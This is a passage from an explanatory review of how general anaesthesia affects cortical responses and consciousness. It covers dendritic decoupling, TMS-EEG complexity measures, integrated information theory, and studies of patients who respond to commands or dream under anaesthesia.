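The coupling between tuft and cell body depends on receptors for glutamate and acetylcholine, and on the thalamus. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* cites evidence that silencing a higher-order thalamic nucleus is enough to uncouple the two. These findings suggest how arousal systems below the cortex might make feedback effective. They also fit the experiment in which physostigmine, which increases the action of acetylcholine, woke volunteers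 during a propofol infusion.

### From dendrites to a theory of consciousness

In dendritic integration theory, this coupling lets signals circulate between cortical areas and the thalamus and give rise to the widespread activity that accompanies consciousness. The circulation stops when layer 5 neurons are uncoupled. In *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness*, Aru, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) used an early version of the theory to predict that cortical processing without layer 5 pyramidal neurons is unconscious. The theory could supply a cellular mechanism for recurrent processing theory, and Suzuki and Aru think it is also compatible with global workspace theory. Evidence for uncoupling would therefore not decide between those two theories.

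The assembly experiments do not fit the theory neatly. Suzuki and Aru argue that uncoupling also occurs in non-REM sleep, citing recordings in which the tufts of layer 5 neurons followed certain sleep rhythms while the cell bodies did not. But Muller's mice kept their distinct assemblies in non-REM sleep. If both findings are right, uncoupling alone does not make evoked activity look like spontaneous activity, and the two effects of anaesthesia need at least partly separate explanations. The comparison is loose, though, because Bathellier's group imaged layers 2 and 3, not layer 5.

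Other laboratories have found related changes in dendrites. Suzuki and Aru describe a study in which layer 5 neurons across the cortex began to fire in synchrony under several anaesthetics, while their tufts became less synchronised with their cell bodies. These changes coincided with the loss and recovery of consciousness and did not appear in other cell types. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, compared signals in the upper dendrite and near the cell body of the same layer 5 neurons in mice. Under anaesthesia, the upper dendritic signals were smaller than expected from the relation between the two sites measured in waking.

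This independently supports a strong effect on the upper dendrites, but it does not replicate the 2020 experiment. A smaller dendritic signal could mean that less feedback arrived, whereas Suzuki and Larkum supplied the input themselves and found that it did not get through. *Information theoretic evidence for layer- and frequency-specific changes in cortical information processing* offers less direct support. It links changes in cortical signals under anaesthesia to a loss of thalamic input to the same dendrites, but the researchers acknowledge that the link to unconsciousness depends heavily on assumptions from predictive processing.

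Francioni's team also suppressed the upper dendrites in awake mice by activating inhibitory neurons in layer 1. The mice had been learning to turn an image on a screen by changing the activity of a few of their own neurons. The suppression disrupted this learning but did not put the mice to sleep. A defender of the theory can reasonably reply that unconsciousness requires uncoupling across much of the cortex, and the team suppressed dendrites in only one cortical region. Nobody has yet uncoupled the dendrites throughout an awake animal's cortex to see whether it loses consciousness.

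It would be just as useful to do the reverse experiment and restore the coupling while keeping the anaesthetic constant. Suzuki and Aru cite a result much like the one in which carbachol in the prefrontal cortex woke rats, and consider it consistent with their findings. But such drugs affect many kinds of neuron, so the animals may have woken for a reason other than restored coupling. *Dendro-somatic Coupling and global neuronal signaling (Cortical Coupling)*, Humboldt University of Berlin's description of Larkum's project, still presents as a hypothesis the idea that dendritic coupling regulates the flow of information around the brain.

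Seignette (2026), in the conference abstract *Somato-dendritic decoupling of L5 pyramidal neurons across sleep-wake states*, reports that activity in the upper dendrites of mouse layer 5 neurons fell in REM sleep while the cell bodies fired as much as before or more. People woken from REM sleep often describe vivid dreams, so if the same decoupling occurs in people, it cannot be sufficient for unconsciousness. It might still explain why dreamers are unaware of their surroundings. The evidence is preliminary, because reduced activity in a dendrite does not prove that its signals fail to reach the cell body, and nobody knows what a mouse experiences in REM sleep.

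Anatomy also makes it uncertain whether the theory extends to people. *Non-apical plateau potentials and persistent firing induced by metabotropic cholinergic modulation* notes that neurons in layers 2 and 3 of primates have much longer apical dendrites than those of rodents, with different electrical properties, and in some respects behave more like rodent layer 5 cells. It is not known whether these primate neurons also combine feedback with sensory input in the same way. If they do, the switch in a human cortex would not be confined to layer 5. Neither the 2020 dendrite experiment nor the 2022 assembly experiment used propofol, the drug used in most of the human recordings, so it is unknown whether either effect occurred in the patients who stopped responding to clicks and words.

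## Magnetic pulses and the spread of the cortical response

When a sound or a flash produces a weaker response under anaesthesia, the cortex may have received a weaker signal. Isoflurane, for example, greatly reduced the thalamic input to the auditory cortex of mice. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) avoids most of this problem because it excites the cortex directly. A coil on the scalp delivers a magnetic pulse of one to two tesla that lasts about a millisecond, according to *Eyes Open on Sleep and Wake*. The pulse induces electric currents that make neurons in the tissue underneath fire, and EEG electrodes record the activity that follows. If that activity doesn't reach other areas, the reason cannot be blocked sensory input.

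The pulse still causes some sensory input because the coil clicks and taps the scalp, so researchers usually play a masking noise. The cortex and thalamus also exchange signals constantly, so a drug that acts on the thalamus could still cut the response short after it has begun.

### A response that stays where it starts

Researchers first used this method to compare sleep with waking. In a 2005 experiment that Destexhe and colleagues describe, a pulse to the waking cortex set off waves of activity that travelled to nearby and distant areas. In deep non-REM sleep, the initial local response was stronger than in waking, but it died out quickly and did not spread.

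In *Breakdown in cortical effective connectivity during midazolam-induced loss of consciousness*, Ferrarelli and colleagues (2010) gave six healthy volunteers midazolam, a sedative that strengthens GABA-A receptors, until the volunteers no longer responded to mild prodding or shaking. The researchers applied magnetic pulses to the right premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements. Under midazolam, the pulses still activated the cortex beneath the coil, but the activity stayed local and soon faded. Prodding is a fairly weak test of unconsciousness, and midazolam causes amnesia, so the experiment is better evidence about the spread of cortical activity than about experience.

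*Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (Sarasso, Boly and colleagues, 2015) compared the three drugs in 18 healthy volunteers, six for each drug. Half of each group received pulses over the premotor cortex and half over the parietal cortex. The team delivered 150 to 200 pulses, about one every two seconds, while the volunteers were awake and again once they had stopped responding to any external stimulus.

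Propofol had no significant effect on the overall strength of the response in the first 90 ms but weakened it after that. The activity did not spread from the stimulated site, and its total extent across the cortex and over time fell to 31% of the waking level. Xenon produced a slow wave that was larger than the waking response and spread over much of the cortex. Under ketamine the response looked much like the waking one, with a peak that moved between distant areas. Its strength fell significantly only at about 250 to 280 ms.

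The volunteers' reports also differed. None of the 12 who received propofol or xenon described any experience, although one in the xenon group had a vague impression of having felt something just before waking. All six who received ketamine described long, vivid dreams that had a story and were unrelated to the room. They gave these reports a few minutes after they began responding again and confirmed them an hour later.

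The people given propofol or xenon may have dreamt and forgotten. Sarasso and colleagues consider this unlikely for all 12, because they were healthy, had received only one drug and answered questions within minutes. But anaesthetics also block memory, and prompt questioning cannot recover an experience that the brain never stored. The ketamine reports are stronger evidence. Some of the volunteers hallucinated as they woke, but they could tell this phase apart from the longer dream before it.

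Ketamine can therefore leave a person conscious but unresponsive. The patients in Plourde's experiment who had strong 40 Hz responses to clicks under ketamine but did not answer commands may have been dreaming. This would be only a partial explanation, because someone whose dream has nothing to do with the room is presumably not hearing the clicks.

Sarasso and colleagues point out that ketamine suppresses the P3b, the late wave evoked by rare sounds, about as much as propofol does, even at doses too low to cause anaesthesia. A test based on that wave could class someone who is dreaming vividly as unconscious. They suggest that responses like the P3b depend on a person's connection to the surroundings, while the response to a magnetic pulse depends on the brain's capacity for experience of any kind. On this view, the pulse tests that capacity. An awake person who receives one over the premotor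 cortex typically notices little beyond the click and tap of the coil, so the complex response is not the neural correlate of a particular experience.

### Calculating the index

Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced a way to express the response as one number, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). The calculation has five steps:

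1. Average the EEG from 60 electrodes over at least 150 pulses, and use a model of the head to estimate the current at thousands of points on the cortex. Many different patterns of current could produce the same voltages on the scalp, so this is a best estimate.
2. Set a threshold for each point, so that only currents larger than chance variation would produce count as a response to the pulse.
3. Build a table with one row for each point and one column for each moment in the first 300 ms. Write 1 where the current exceeds the threshold and 0 everywhere else.
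4. Treat the table as one long string of digits and count how many different pieces are needed to describe it. This count, c, is the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity.
5. Correct the count for the length of the string and for the proportion of 1s.

The fourth step is easiest to follow with short strings. Start at the left and let a piece grow for as long as the same run of digits also begins somewhere earlier in the string. Cut the piece at the first digit that makes it new, then start the next one. Here are two strings of 16 digits, each with eight 1s, cut up in this way:

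- 0101010101010101 becomes 0 · 1 · 01010101010101
- 0110001011100011 becomes 0 · 1 · 10 · 001 · 0111 · 00011

The first string has three pieces, because everything after the second digit repeats what came before. The second string has six, so it takes twice as many pieces to describe, even though both strings contain the same amount of "activity".

The fifth step uses this formula:

PCI = c log₂L / (L × H), where H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

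L is the length of the string and p is the proportion of 1s. H is largest, at 1, when half the digits are 1s, and falls to 0.47 when only a tenth are. A string made up mostly of 0s is easy to compress whatever its pattern, and dividing by H corrects for this. In the examples, L is 16, log₂L is 4 and H is 1, so the results are 3 × 4/16 = 0.75 and 6 × 4/16 = 1.5. The second exceeds 1 only because the string is so short. A very long random string gives a value close to 1.

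The index is high only when many areas respond and do so differently from one another. Under propofol the response stays local, so most rows of the table are blank. Under xenon it spreads everywhere in the same form, so many rows are nearly identical. Both tables compress well, so the index is low in both cases.

These are the values that Sarasso and colleagues found, as means with ranges in brackets:

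| Drug | PCI when awake | PCI when unresponsive | Volunteers who reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0.50 (0.42–0.59) | 0.24 (0.20–0.30) | 0 of 6 |
| Xenon | 0.47 (0.44–0.53) | 0.17 (0.08–0.24) | 0 of 6 |
| Ketamine | 0.48 (0.41–0.58) | 0.44 (0.35–0.55) | 6 of 6 |

The lowest complexity value under ketamine was higher than the highest under either of the other drugs. But everyone who received the same drug gave the same kind of report, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the drug from the effect of having an experience. As evidence that complexity goes with experience, the results are closer to three observations, one per drug, than to 18, one per person. A stronger test would give everyone the same drug and compare those who dreamt with those who did not.

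The threshold might also exaggerate the effect of propofol. Propofol produces frequent large slow waves, which make the background more variable and could hide a weak distant response. This cannot explain the xenon result, because slow waves were even more frequent under xenon and the pulse still produced significant activity over most of the cortex.

### The cut-off

Casali's team calculated the index for 32 healthy people. In 110 waking sessions it ranged from 0.44 to 0.67, regardless of where the team placed the coil or how strong the pulse was, as long as the pulse produced a clear response. In 42 sessions during non-REM sleep or under midazolam, propofol or xenon, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.31. Six people under lighter propofol sedation, who responded only to a loud call or a prod, had values between these ranges, from 0.34 to 0.42. One sleeper scored 0.46 in REM sleep and described a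 dream on waking.

Researchers use a cut-off of 0.31 for the index, the highest value that Casali's team found in people they classed as unconscious. Destexhe and colleagues report that the index was later tested in 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries but able to communicate, and that this cut-off separated conscious from unconscious states with almost 100% accuracy.

That accuracy is impressive, but behaviour and later reports determined which states counted as unconscious. If some people had experiences they forgot, the benchmark contains errors that no statistical test can reveal. The margin can also be narrow, as values under midazolam ran from 0.23 right up to 0.31.

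The index is most useful in practice when a patient cannot report anything. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, tested it on a separate sample of 24 people with severe brain injuries. It exceeded the cut-off in 92% of those in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, and in 4 of the 11 patients who showed no such signs. Those four may have been conscious but unable to show it, or their results may have been false positives. There is currently no independent way to find out.

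### Why the response breaks off

Recordings from inside the brain suggest that complexity is lost because a period of neuronal silence breaks the chain of cause and effect started by the pulse. Destexhe and colleagues describe a study of eight people with epilepsy, whose doctors stimulated the cortex with single electrical pulses through implanted electrodes. When the patients were awake, the activity that followed kept a consistent timing from trial to trial for about half a second. In non-REM sleep, the pulse set off a slow wave during which neurons seemed to fall silent. Activity then resumed, but its timing no longer depended on the pulse.

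Anaesthetics seem to have a similar effect. In *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* (2021), Arena, Comolatti and colleagues stimulated the cortex of rats through implanted electrodes. The response was complex when the rats were awake and much simpler under propofol or sevoflurane. The team thinks brief silent periods after the pulse are a likely cause of the simpler response.

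In slices of cortex, drugs that imitate acetylcholine and noradrenaline made the response to an electrical pulse more complex. Kainate did not, although it also makes neurons more excitable, so greater excitability does not always restore complexity. These results fit the idea that arousal systems keep cortical neurons from falling silent after each burst. They may also help to explain the effects of ketamine, which, unlike some other anaesthetics, raises acetylcholine in the cortex of animals.

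*A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* reports that blocking NMDA receptors, ketamine's best-known target, lowered the index in simulations of a whole human brain, as did strengthening GABA-A receptors. Xenon also blocks NMDA receptors and lowered the index in people, as the simulations predict, but ketamine barely lowered it. Sarasso and colleagues suggest that xenon differs because it also opens certain potassium channels, which makes neurons more likely to stop firing.

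Destexhe and colleagues also describe results showing that wider spread is not always a sign of waking. When experimenters deflected the whiskers of mice, the cortical response was brief and local in awake animals, widespread and sustained under a low dose of isoflurane, and smaller again at higher doses. Together with the xenon result, this is a problem for any view that treats a widespread response as sufficient for consciousness. A defender could reply that the lightly anaesthetised mice may have felt the touch, but it would be strange if they felt it more than the awake ones.

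The loss of spread also varies between areas. In awake monkeys, electrical stimulation of the prefrontal cortex affected distant sites in that area as strongly as near ones, but under anaesthesia the effect weakened with distance. In the posterior parietal cortex, the effect already weakened with distance when the monkeys were awake.

### Integrated information theory

The index grew out of the integrated information theory of Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist who also co-wrote the 2013 and 2015 studies. The theory starts from two features of experience. Each experience is specific, because it differs from a vast number of others a person could have had, and unified, because nobody sees the left half of a scene separately from the right. Tononi argues that the physical basis of experience must therefore have many possible states that make a difference to one another, and must not divide into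 independent parts.

The theory measures this with Φ (phi), roughly the information that a system's present state carries about its past beyond what its parts carry separately. Two pairs of neurons illustrate an early version of the measure. Each neuron is either on or off, and all combinations are equally likely at the start.

In one pair of neurons, each neuron copies its own previous state. The pair's present state reveals its whole previous state, which is 2 bits of information. Each neuron alone reveals 1 bit about its own past, so the two neurons taken separately account for both bits, and Φ is 0. In the other pair, each neuron copies its partner. The pair's present state again reveals 2 bits about its past, but neither neuron alone reveals anything about its own, so Φ is 2 bits. The two pairs are equally active and differ only in how their neurons are connected.

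A third pair, in which both neurons switch on whatever happened before, would carry no information about its past, so Φ would again be 0. The cortex under propofol resembles the first pair because its parts stop affecting one another, while under xenon it resembles the third because widely separated areas do the same thing. On this theory, a cortex whose parts do not form an integrated whole supports no experience, even if it is full of activity, including strong evoked responses. Someone who accepts the theory would not expect a normal response in primary auditory cortex to be enough for hearing.

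### The index and the theory

Casali's index measures how far one averaged response can be compressed, at the resolution of scalp EEG. It does not measure Φ, which would require comparing the whole system with every way of dividing it. Sixty elements can be split into two groups in about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ ways, and a brain has billions of neurons. The index could be an excellent guide to consciousness even if integrated information theory were false.

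Other theories also predict that complexity should fall when consciousness is lost. Global workspace theory requires information to be broadcast across the brain. A response that stays at the stimulated site is not broadcast, and one that is the same in every area carries little information. *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* notes that both this theory and Tononi's integrated information theory link consciousness to complex activity. Casali's paper cites workspace theorists alongside Tononi when it explains why complexity should matter. Recurrent processing theory is compatible with the timing in Casali's data. The index levelled off at about 100 ms in unconscious people but kept rising in awake people, and feedback between areas should be well under way by then.

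To support integrated information theory over its rivals, an experiment would have to test a claim that they deny. For example, the theory implies that silent neurons can contribute to an experience if they are able to fire, but not if something has prevented them from firing. A pulse that sets off activity does not test this.

It is also unclear whether high complexity is sufficient for experience. Researchers have measured versions of the index in slices of cortex and in cultured cells, which few people suspect are conscious. Destexhe and colleagues caution that these adapted versions cannot be used to infer consciousness. The cut-off of 0.31 was validated on human brains stimulated and recorded in a particular way, and that validation does not justify using it for other systems.

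### Simpler measures and newer results

The original method is difficult to use at the bedside because it needs at least 60 electrodes and a model of the sources. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, an expert review from 2026, describes a faster version that needs fewer electrodes and counts transitions between states of the response. The faster version's sensitivity was 91.9%, slightly below the original's, and it still found high complexity in some patients diagnosed as vegetative.

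Some measures use spontaneous EEG activity and need no magnetic pulse. EEG power falls as frequency rises, and Chauhan and Khan report that this fall becomes much steeper under propofol and xenon but stays close to its waking slope under ketamine. The slope correlates with the perturbational index. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* uses how richly spontaneous activity varies over time. Destexhe and colleagues report that, across groups, its measures distinguished waking from anaesthesia about as well as the perturbational index did. The comparison used data from Sarasso's 18 volunteers, so it is not independent confirmation.

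If such measures hold up in larger samples, they will weaken one argument for the pulse. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience*, also from 2026, argues that disturbing the brain reveals properties that spontaneous recordings do not, such as how well it integrates activity. This may be true in principle, but so far the extra information has not clearly improved the classification of anaesthetised people.

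Ketamine also raises doubts about using spontaneous complexity as a scale of consciousness. Chauhan and Khan report that doses too low to cause anaesthesia raise complexity above the normal waking level. At anaesthetic doses, it swings between low and high values before settling near the waking level. It seems unlikely that a mildly drugged person is more conscious than a sober one, but the drug may make their experience more varied or less orderly. Complexity would then reflect what people experience as well as whether they experience anything. Averaging the response to 150 or more pulses would hide any rapid swings of this kind, so the high perturbational values under ketamine do not show that the volunteers were dreaming the whole time.

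## Patients who respond or dream under anaesthesia

Most of the experiments described so far counted people and animals as unconscious because they had stopped responding. The volunteers who dreamt under ketamine show that this can be wrong. Under other routine anaesthetics, some patients follow spoken commands and later remember nothing, and many volunteers describe a dream when they wake. If the patients whose cortex responded to clicks and words were having experiences like these, their recordings do not show cortical activity without consciousness.

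### Commands to a hand that can still move

Surgical patients who need a breathing tube usually receive a muscle relaxant, which paralyses them, so they cannot move to show it if they are awake. The isolated forearm technique, which researchers have used for more than 40 years, leaves one hand able to move. University of Auckland's *ConsCIOUS2* describes how the anaesthetist gives the anaesthetic, then inflates a cuff around one forearm to 50 mmHg above the patient's systolic blood pressure before giving the relaxant, so that blood cannot carry the relaxant into the hand.

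Just before intubation (placing a tube in the windpipe), a researcher says the patient's name and "squeeze my hand". Within ten seconds of the tube passing the vocal cords, the researcher gives more commands, including one to squeeze twice if in pain. A monitor then checks that the hand can still move, which rules out muscle relaxant leaking past the cuff as the reason for a lack of response. Because patients answer at the time, the test does not depend on what they remember. Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018) call it the current gold standard for detecting connected consciousness.

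Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, tested 260 adults at six sites during routine care. Twelve (4.6%) squeezed on command, and five of those signalled pain. None of the 253 patients questioned later remembered anything from the operation. Memories of being awake are much rarer than these responses. Odor (2026), in *Accidental awareness during general anaesthesia*, gives a rate of 1 to 2 in 1,000 patients when researchers ask directly, and 1 in 19,600 when patients report it unprompted.

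The responders were younger than the other patients (39 against 51 on average), so Lennertz and colleagues repeated the test in 338 patients aged 18 to 40. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) reports that 11% responded and that about half of these signalled pain. With 338 patients, the 95% confidence interval around 11% is about 8 to 15%. Women were more likely to respond than men. Nobody remembered the commands, although one person clearly recalled the surgery.

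A squeeze might be a reflex or a restless movement, so Lennertz's team also spoke a nonsense statement to the patients. Thirteen patients squeezed after the command but not after the nonsense, and four did the opposite. If the words made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. So some patients probably understood the command, but some of the other squeezes may have been unrelated to it. A second squeeze to signal pain is more convincing, because the patient has to understand the condition and check whether they are in pain.

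Both studies tested patients around the time of intubation, which is a strong stimulus and comes soon after the first injection of anaesthetic, when the drug may already be wearing off. In the study by Sanders and colleagues, patients who received an anaesthetic gas before intubation had about a fifth of the odds of responding. Lennertz's team likewise found fewer responses when the anaesthetic continued without a gap. The rate during surgery under steady anaesthesia may therefore be much lower. However, Sanders and colleagues consider their figure conservative, and earlier experiments suggested that as many as 37% of patients respond after a painful stimulus.

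A more recent result also suggests that responses are rarer in other conditions. Pandit (2025), in *Absence of Movement to Command With a Pseudo-"Isolated Forearm Technique"*, reports no movement to command in patients who were breathing for themselves, had received no relaxant and were monitored with the bispectral index. This is consistent with the higher rates, because a breathing, unparalysed patient can show signs of waking that prompt the anaesthetist to give more drug. In the 2017 study, responders had higher average depth-monitor scores than other patients before intubation (54 against 42), but the scores overlapped too much to identify who would respond.

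### Dreams under propofol and dexmedetomidine

The forearm test cannot detect disconnected consciousness, because a dreaming patient has no reason to squeeze a hand. Researchers have to wake people and ask what they experienced. Valli, Radek and colleagues (2023) did this with 39 healthy men at the University of Turku in *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep*. They gave rising doses of dexmedetomidine to 20 men and propofol to 19. The men heard sentences in sets of ten and squeezed a left or right handle to show whether the last word of each made sense. The team counted a man as unresponsive when he answered none of the ten.

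The researchers then called his name and nudged his shoulder while the drug continued at the same rate. If he woke, they asked at once whether he had dreamt, and held a full interview about seven and a half minutes later, after a brain scan. They let him become unresponsive again and repeated the procedure. Finally, they raised the dose by half, then stopped the drug and interviewed him once he had recovered.

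Of the 76 interviews, 53 (70%) contained a specific experience. In another seven, the volunteer felt sure that he had experienced something but could not say what. The two drugs gave similar results, with specific experiences in 22 of 30 interviews after propofol and 31 of 46 after dexmedetomidine. The team sorted the 53 reports into types, which could overlap:

| Type of experience | Reports |
|---|---|
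| Dreaming, unrelated to the laboratory | 33 |
| Elements of the laboratory that the man could have remembered from before | 47 |
| Awareness of something that happened during the session and that he could not have expected | 3 |

Some reports combined a dream with the real setting, such as a girlfriend sitting on the scanner bed and discussing holiday plans. Valli and colleagues accept that some of the laboratory elements may have come from sounds or touches perceived at the time. The boundary between connected and disconnected experience may therefore be gradual.

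Such memories can also change quickly. On five occasions, a man said immediately after waking that he had dreamt, but could describe nothing in the full interview. On fifteen, a man first said that he had not dreamt, but later described something related to the laboratory. He may not have thought of it as a dream, or it may have occurred after he woke. The timing of experiences reported after the highest dose is even less certain, because those interviews took place a median of 15 minutes after the propofol was stopped and 32 minutes after the dexmedetomidine.

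Another Turku experiment, which compared several drugs in 160 men, gave lower figures for propofol. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* reports disconnected experiences in 4 of 11 men interviewed after propofol, 5 of 11 after sevoflurane and 15 of 18 after dexmedetomidine. None reported awareness of their surroundings.

All these volunteers received sedative doses, lighter than anaesthesia for surgery. Sikka, Hu and Heifets (2026), in *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, reviewed 157 studies and found that 3 to 8% of patients in large clinical trials remembered a dream, compared with 40 to 80% of volunteers in many experiments. They think patients mostly forget their dreams, because hospital interviews come later and after more disturbance. But surgical doses may also produce fewer dreams. Most studies that looked for a link between dream recall and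 depth of anaesthesia found none, though some found more dreams at lower bispectral scores. Even a vivid report cannot show whether the dream occurred during the operation or in the minutes before waking.

### Separating experience from contact with the surroundings

A cortical response may change between waking and anaesthesia for several reasons, since the person has received a drug, stopped responding, lost contact with their surroundings and perhaps lost all experience. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* criticises the common practice of treating such a comparison as a search for the neural correlate of consciousness. Including people who are dreaming in the comparison can separate loss of contact from loss of experience.

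Darracq, Funk and colleagues (2018) made this comparison in *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia*, using responses to magnetic pulses over the parietal cortex. They reanalysed recordings from eight people under propofol, six under ketamine and seven during sleep, measuring the power of the response in the alpha band (8 to 12 cycles a second) and the low-gamma band (30 to 40).

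| State | Usual experience | Alpha, compared with waking | Low gamma, compared with waking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketamine anaesthesia, REM sleep | Dreams | Lower | No significant change |
| Propofol anaesthesia, non-REM sleep | None, according to the team | Lower | Lower at about 100 ms |

Alpha power fell even in people who were dreaming, so its fall cannot show that experience has stopped. It may instead indicate that the brain has lost contact with the surroundings. Low gamma fell only in the states that the team classed as unconscious, so it is a better candidate marker of experience. If the team had compared only waking and propofol, they would have seen both falls and had no reason to interpret them differently.

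Darracq and colleagues treated the propofol group as unconscious because none of them recalled anything afterwards. This may be wrong, since people in the Turku interviews often reported experiences from periods when they were unresponsive under propofol. Ketamine and propofol also differ in many ways besides their effect on dreams. The team therefore turned to non-REM sleep, in which people dream only some of the time. They woke seven sleepers repeatedly with an alarm and sorted the responses from the preceding 30 seconds by what the sleepers reported. Compared with waking, alpha was lower before reports of a dream, and low gamma was lower before reports of nothing.

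This holds the sleep stage constant, which a comparison of waking with anaesthesia cannot do. But when the team compared the two kinds of sleep directly, the difference in low gamma was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One condition can differ significantly from waking while the other does not, even if the two do not differ reliably from each other. The team also measured power after averaging the trials, so less regular timing across trials could have lowered it even if the individual responses were just as strong.

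Sikka and colleagues describe experiments in which Casey and co-workers made the same kind of comparison under anaesthetics. They repeatedly woke volunteers from dexmedetomidine or propofol sedation and examined the last 20 seconds of EEG before each awakening. Under both drugs, the ratio of fast beta to slow delta activity was lower before reports of no experience than before reports of disconnected experience. This is good evidence of a difference that is not caused by the choice of drug, but it concerns spontaneous activity rather than evoked responses.

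Casey's group also played common and rare tones under dexmedetomidine. In volunteers classed as disconnected, the common tones evoked a late wave, the P3, that had been absent before the drug, and responses to rare and common tones no longer differed. A late cortical wave can follow a tone in someone whose experience seems disconnected from the tone. Because the study compared these responses with waking responses from before the drug, the change may reflect dexmedetomidine itself rather than disconnection.

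### Three descriptions of an unresponsive patient

If a click evokes a clear response in the auditory cortex of a patient who does not move and later remembers nothing, the patient may have had no experience, heard the click and forgotten it, or been dreaming about something else.

| Description | A command at the time | A question immediately after waking |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | No response | Nothing to report |
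| Heard the click, then forgot it | A response, if the patient can still understand and act | A report, if the memory lasts long enough |
| Dreaming, cut off from the click | No response | A dream that does not include the click |

Positive results distinguish these descriptions much better than negative ones. If a patient squeezes a hand on command and later remembers nothing, that is good evidence of experience without memory, and Sanders and Lennertz found such patients. If a patient immediately reports a dream and says they did not hear the sounds, that is good evidence of disconnected experience. A patient who neither moves nor reports anything fits all three descriptions.

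*Study protocol* (Cecconi, Montupil and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment designed to separate hearing from dreaming. The researchers play common and rare tones for 15 minutes to volunteers under mild propofol sedation in a brain scanner. They then wake the volunteers without changing the dose and ask six questions, including whether they heard the tones and whether there were one or two different tones. The planned analysis compares dreaming volunteers who heard the tones with dreaming volunteers who did not. Both groups are unresponsive, so a difference in auditory cortex could not simply reflect the loss of responsiveness. The team discards awakenings after which a volunteer recalls no experience, because these belong to neither group.

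Combining such recordings with commands would help. Montupil, Alnagger and colleagues used the forearm technique in 25 healthy volunteers under propofol and remifentanil, an opioid (*Correlates of connected consciousness assessed by the isolated forearm technique during anaesthesia*). The Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists (ANZCA) describes a project to look for EEG differences between the patients in Lennertz's study who responded and those who did not. If the early response to a click were equally strong in both groups, that response could not determine whether a patient hears a command.

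Forgotten experience is the hardest to detect. Researchers could wake people from the same dose of anaesthetic and vary the delay before the interview. If reports of hearing a sound became much rarer as the delay grew, some of the people who reported nothing after a long delay had probably forgotten it. A brain marker could help with patients who cannot be interviewed, but researchers have to validate it against reports. If some of the people who reported nothing had forgotten an experience, researchers would end up with a marker that classes forgotten experience as no experience.

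### Can a connected minority explain the responses?

The forearm studies show that any one patient in a recording experiment might have been conscious of the sounds, but they do not make it likely that most were. If 95% of patients have a certain cortical response and 11% are connected, then at least 84% of all patients (95 − 11) have the response without being connected, even if every connected patient has it. This minimum falls to 80% if 15% are connected (the upper end of the confidence interval for Lennertz's result) and to 58% if 37% are (the older estimate).

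The same reasoning works for small groups. In the podcast recordings, hippocampal activity was related to the words in all four patients. If each patient had an independent 11% chance of being connected, the chance that at least one was connected would be 37% (1 − 0.89⁴), but the chance that all four were would be about 1 in 6,800 (0.11⁴). If each patient's chance were 37% instead, the chance that all four were connected would be about 1 in 53. The patients had the same kind of operation and similar anaesthetics, so their chances were not fully independent. But the recordings were made during established surgery, when the rate of connectedness is probably lower than just after intubation.

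This calculation counts only patients who squeezed. Others may have heard the command but been too confused or weak to act on it, or lost track of it before they could move. If only a third of connected patients squeeze, an observed rate of 11% means that 33% were connected. For 95% of all patients to be connected, only about 12% of connected patients could be squeezing (0.11/0.95). There is no direct evidence that the test misses so many, but measuring how many it misses would require another way to detect awareness.

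The calculation also does not apply to dreams, because dreamers may not be a minority. In the Turku interviews, people reported either a specific experience or the impression of a forgotten one after 60 of 76 periods of unresponsiveness. A few per cent of surgical patients remember a dream, and the true proportion who dream could be close to that or far higher. So researchers cannot assume that a patient with a normal response to a click was having no experience.

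Dreaming is a weaker objection to the narrower conclusion that the cortex can respond to a stimulus without producing an experience of it. If a patient is dreaming of a beach and does not hear a click, the cortex's response to the click still supports that conclusion. It fails only if the click entered the dream or the patient heard it and forgot. The forearm responders show that patients can hear a stimulus and forget it. But to explain nearly every patient this way, one has to suppose that those who did not respond also heard the stimulus and could not act on it, and the present evidence gives little reason to believe that.

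The dream explanation becomes less plausible at very deep levels of anaesthesia. The experiments that found dreams used doses from which a voice or a nudge could often rouse people, and dreaming was associated with relatively strong fast EEG activity. When Ganes and Lundar's comatose patients received enough thiopentone to flatten the EEG, the cortex still responded to nerve shocks. A dream in that state would occur with almost none of the spontaneous activity that accompanies dreams elsewhere. This is the best evidence that a cortical response can occur with no experience at all, but it is not proof, because scalp electrodes could have missed weak or poorly synchronised activity and the patients could not describe anything. It also applies only to the response to a nerve shock. The people whose responses to clicks, words and podcasts were recorded were under lighter anaesthesia and could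 have been dreaming.

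## Evoked potentials in spine surgery and the microtubule hypothesis

The nerve shocks that Ganes and Lundar gave to comatose patients are also routine in spine surgery. Surgeons who straighten a curved spine can injure the spinal cord, and an anaesthetised patient cannot tell them that a leg has gone numb. Monitoring staff therefore shock a nerve in the leg or arm throughout the operation and record the cortical response from the scalp. If the response shrinks or arrives late, the surgeon can look for the cause before the injury becomes permanent.

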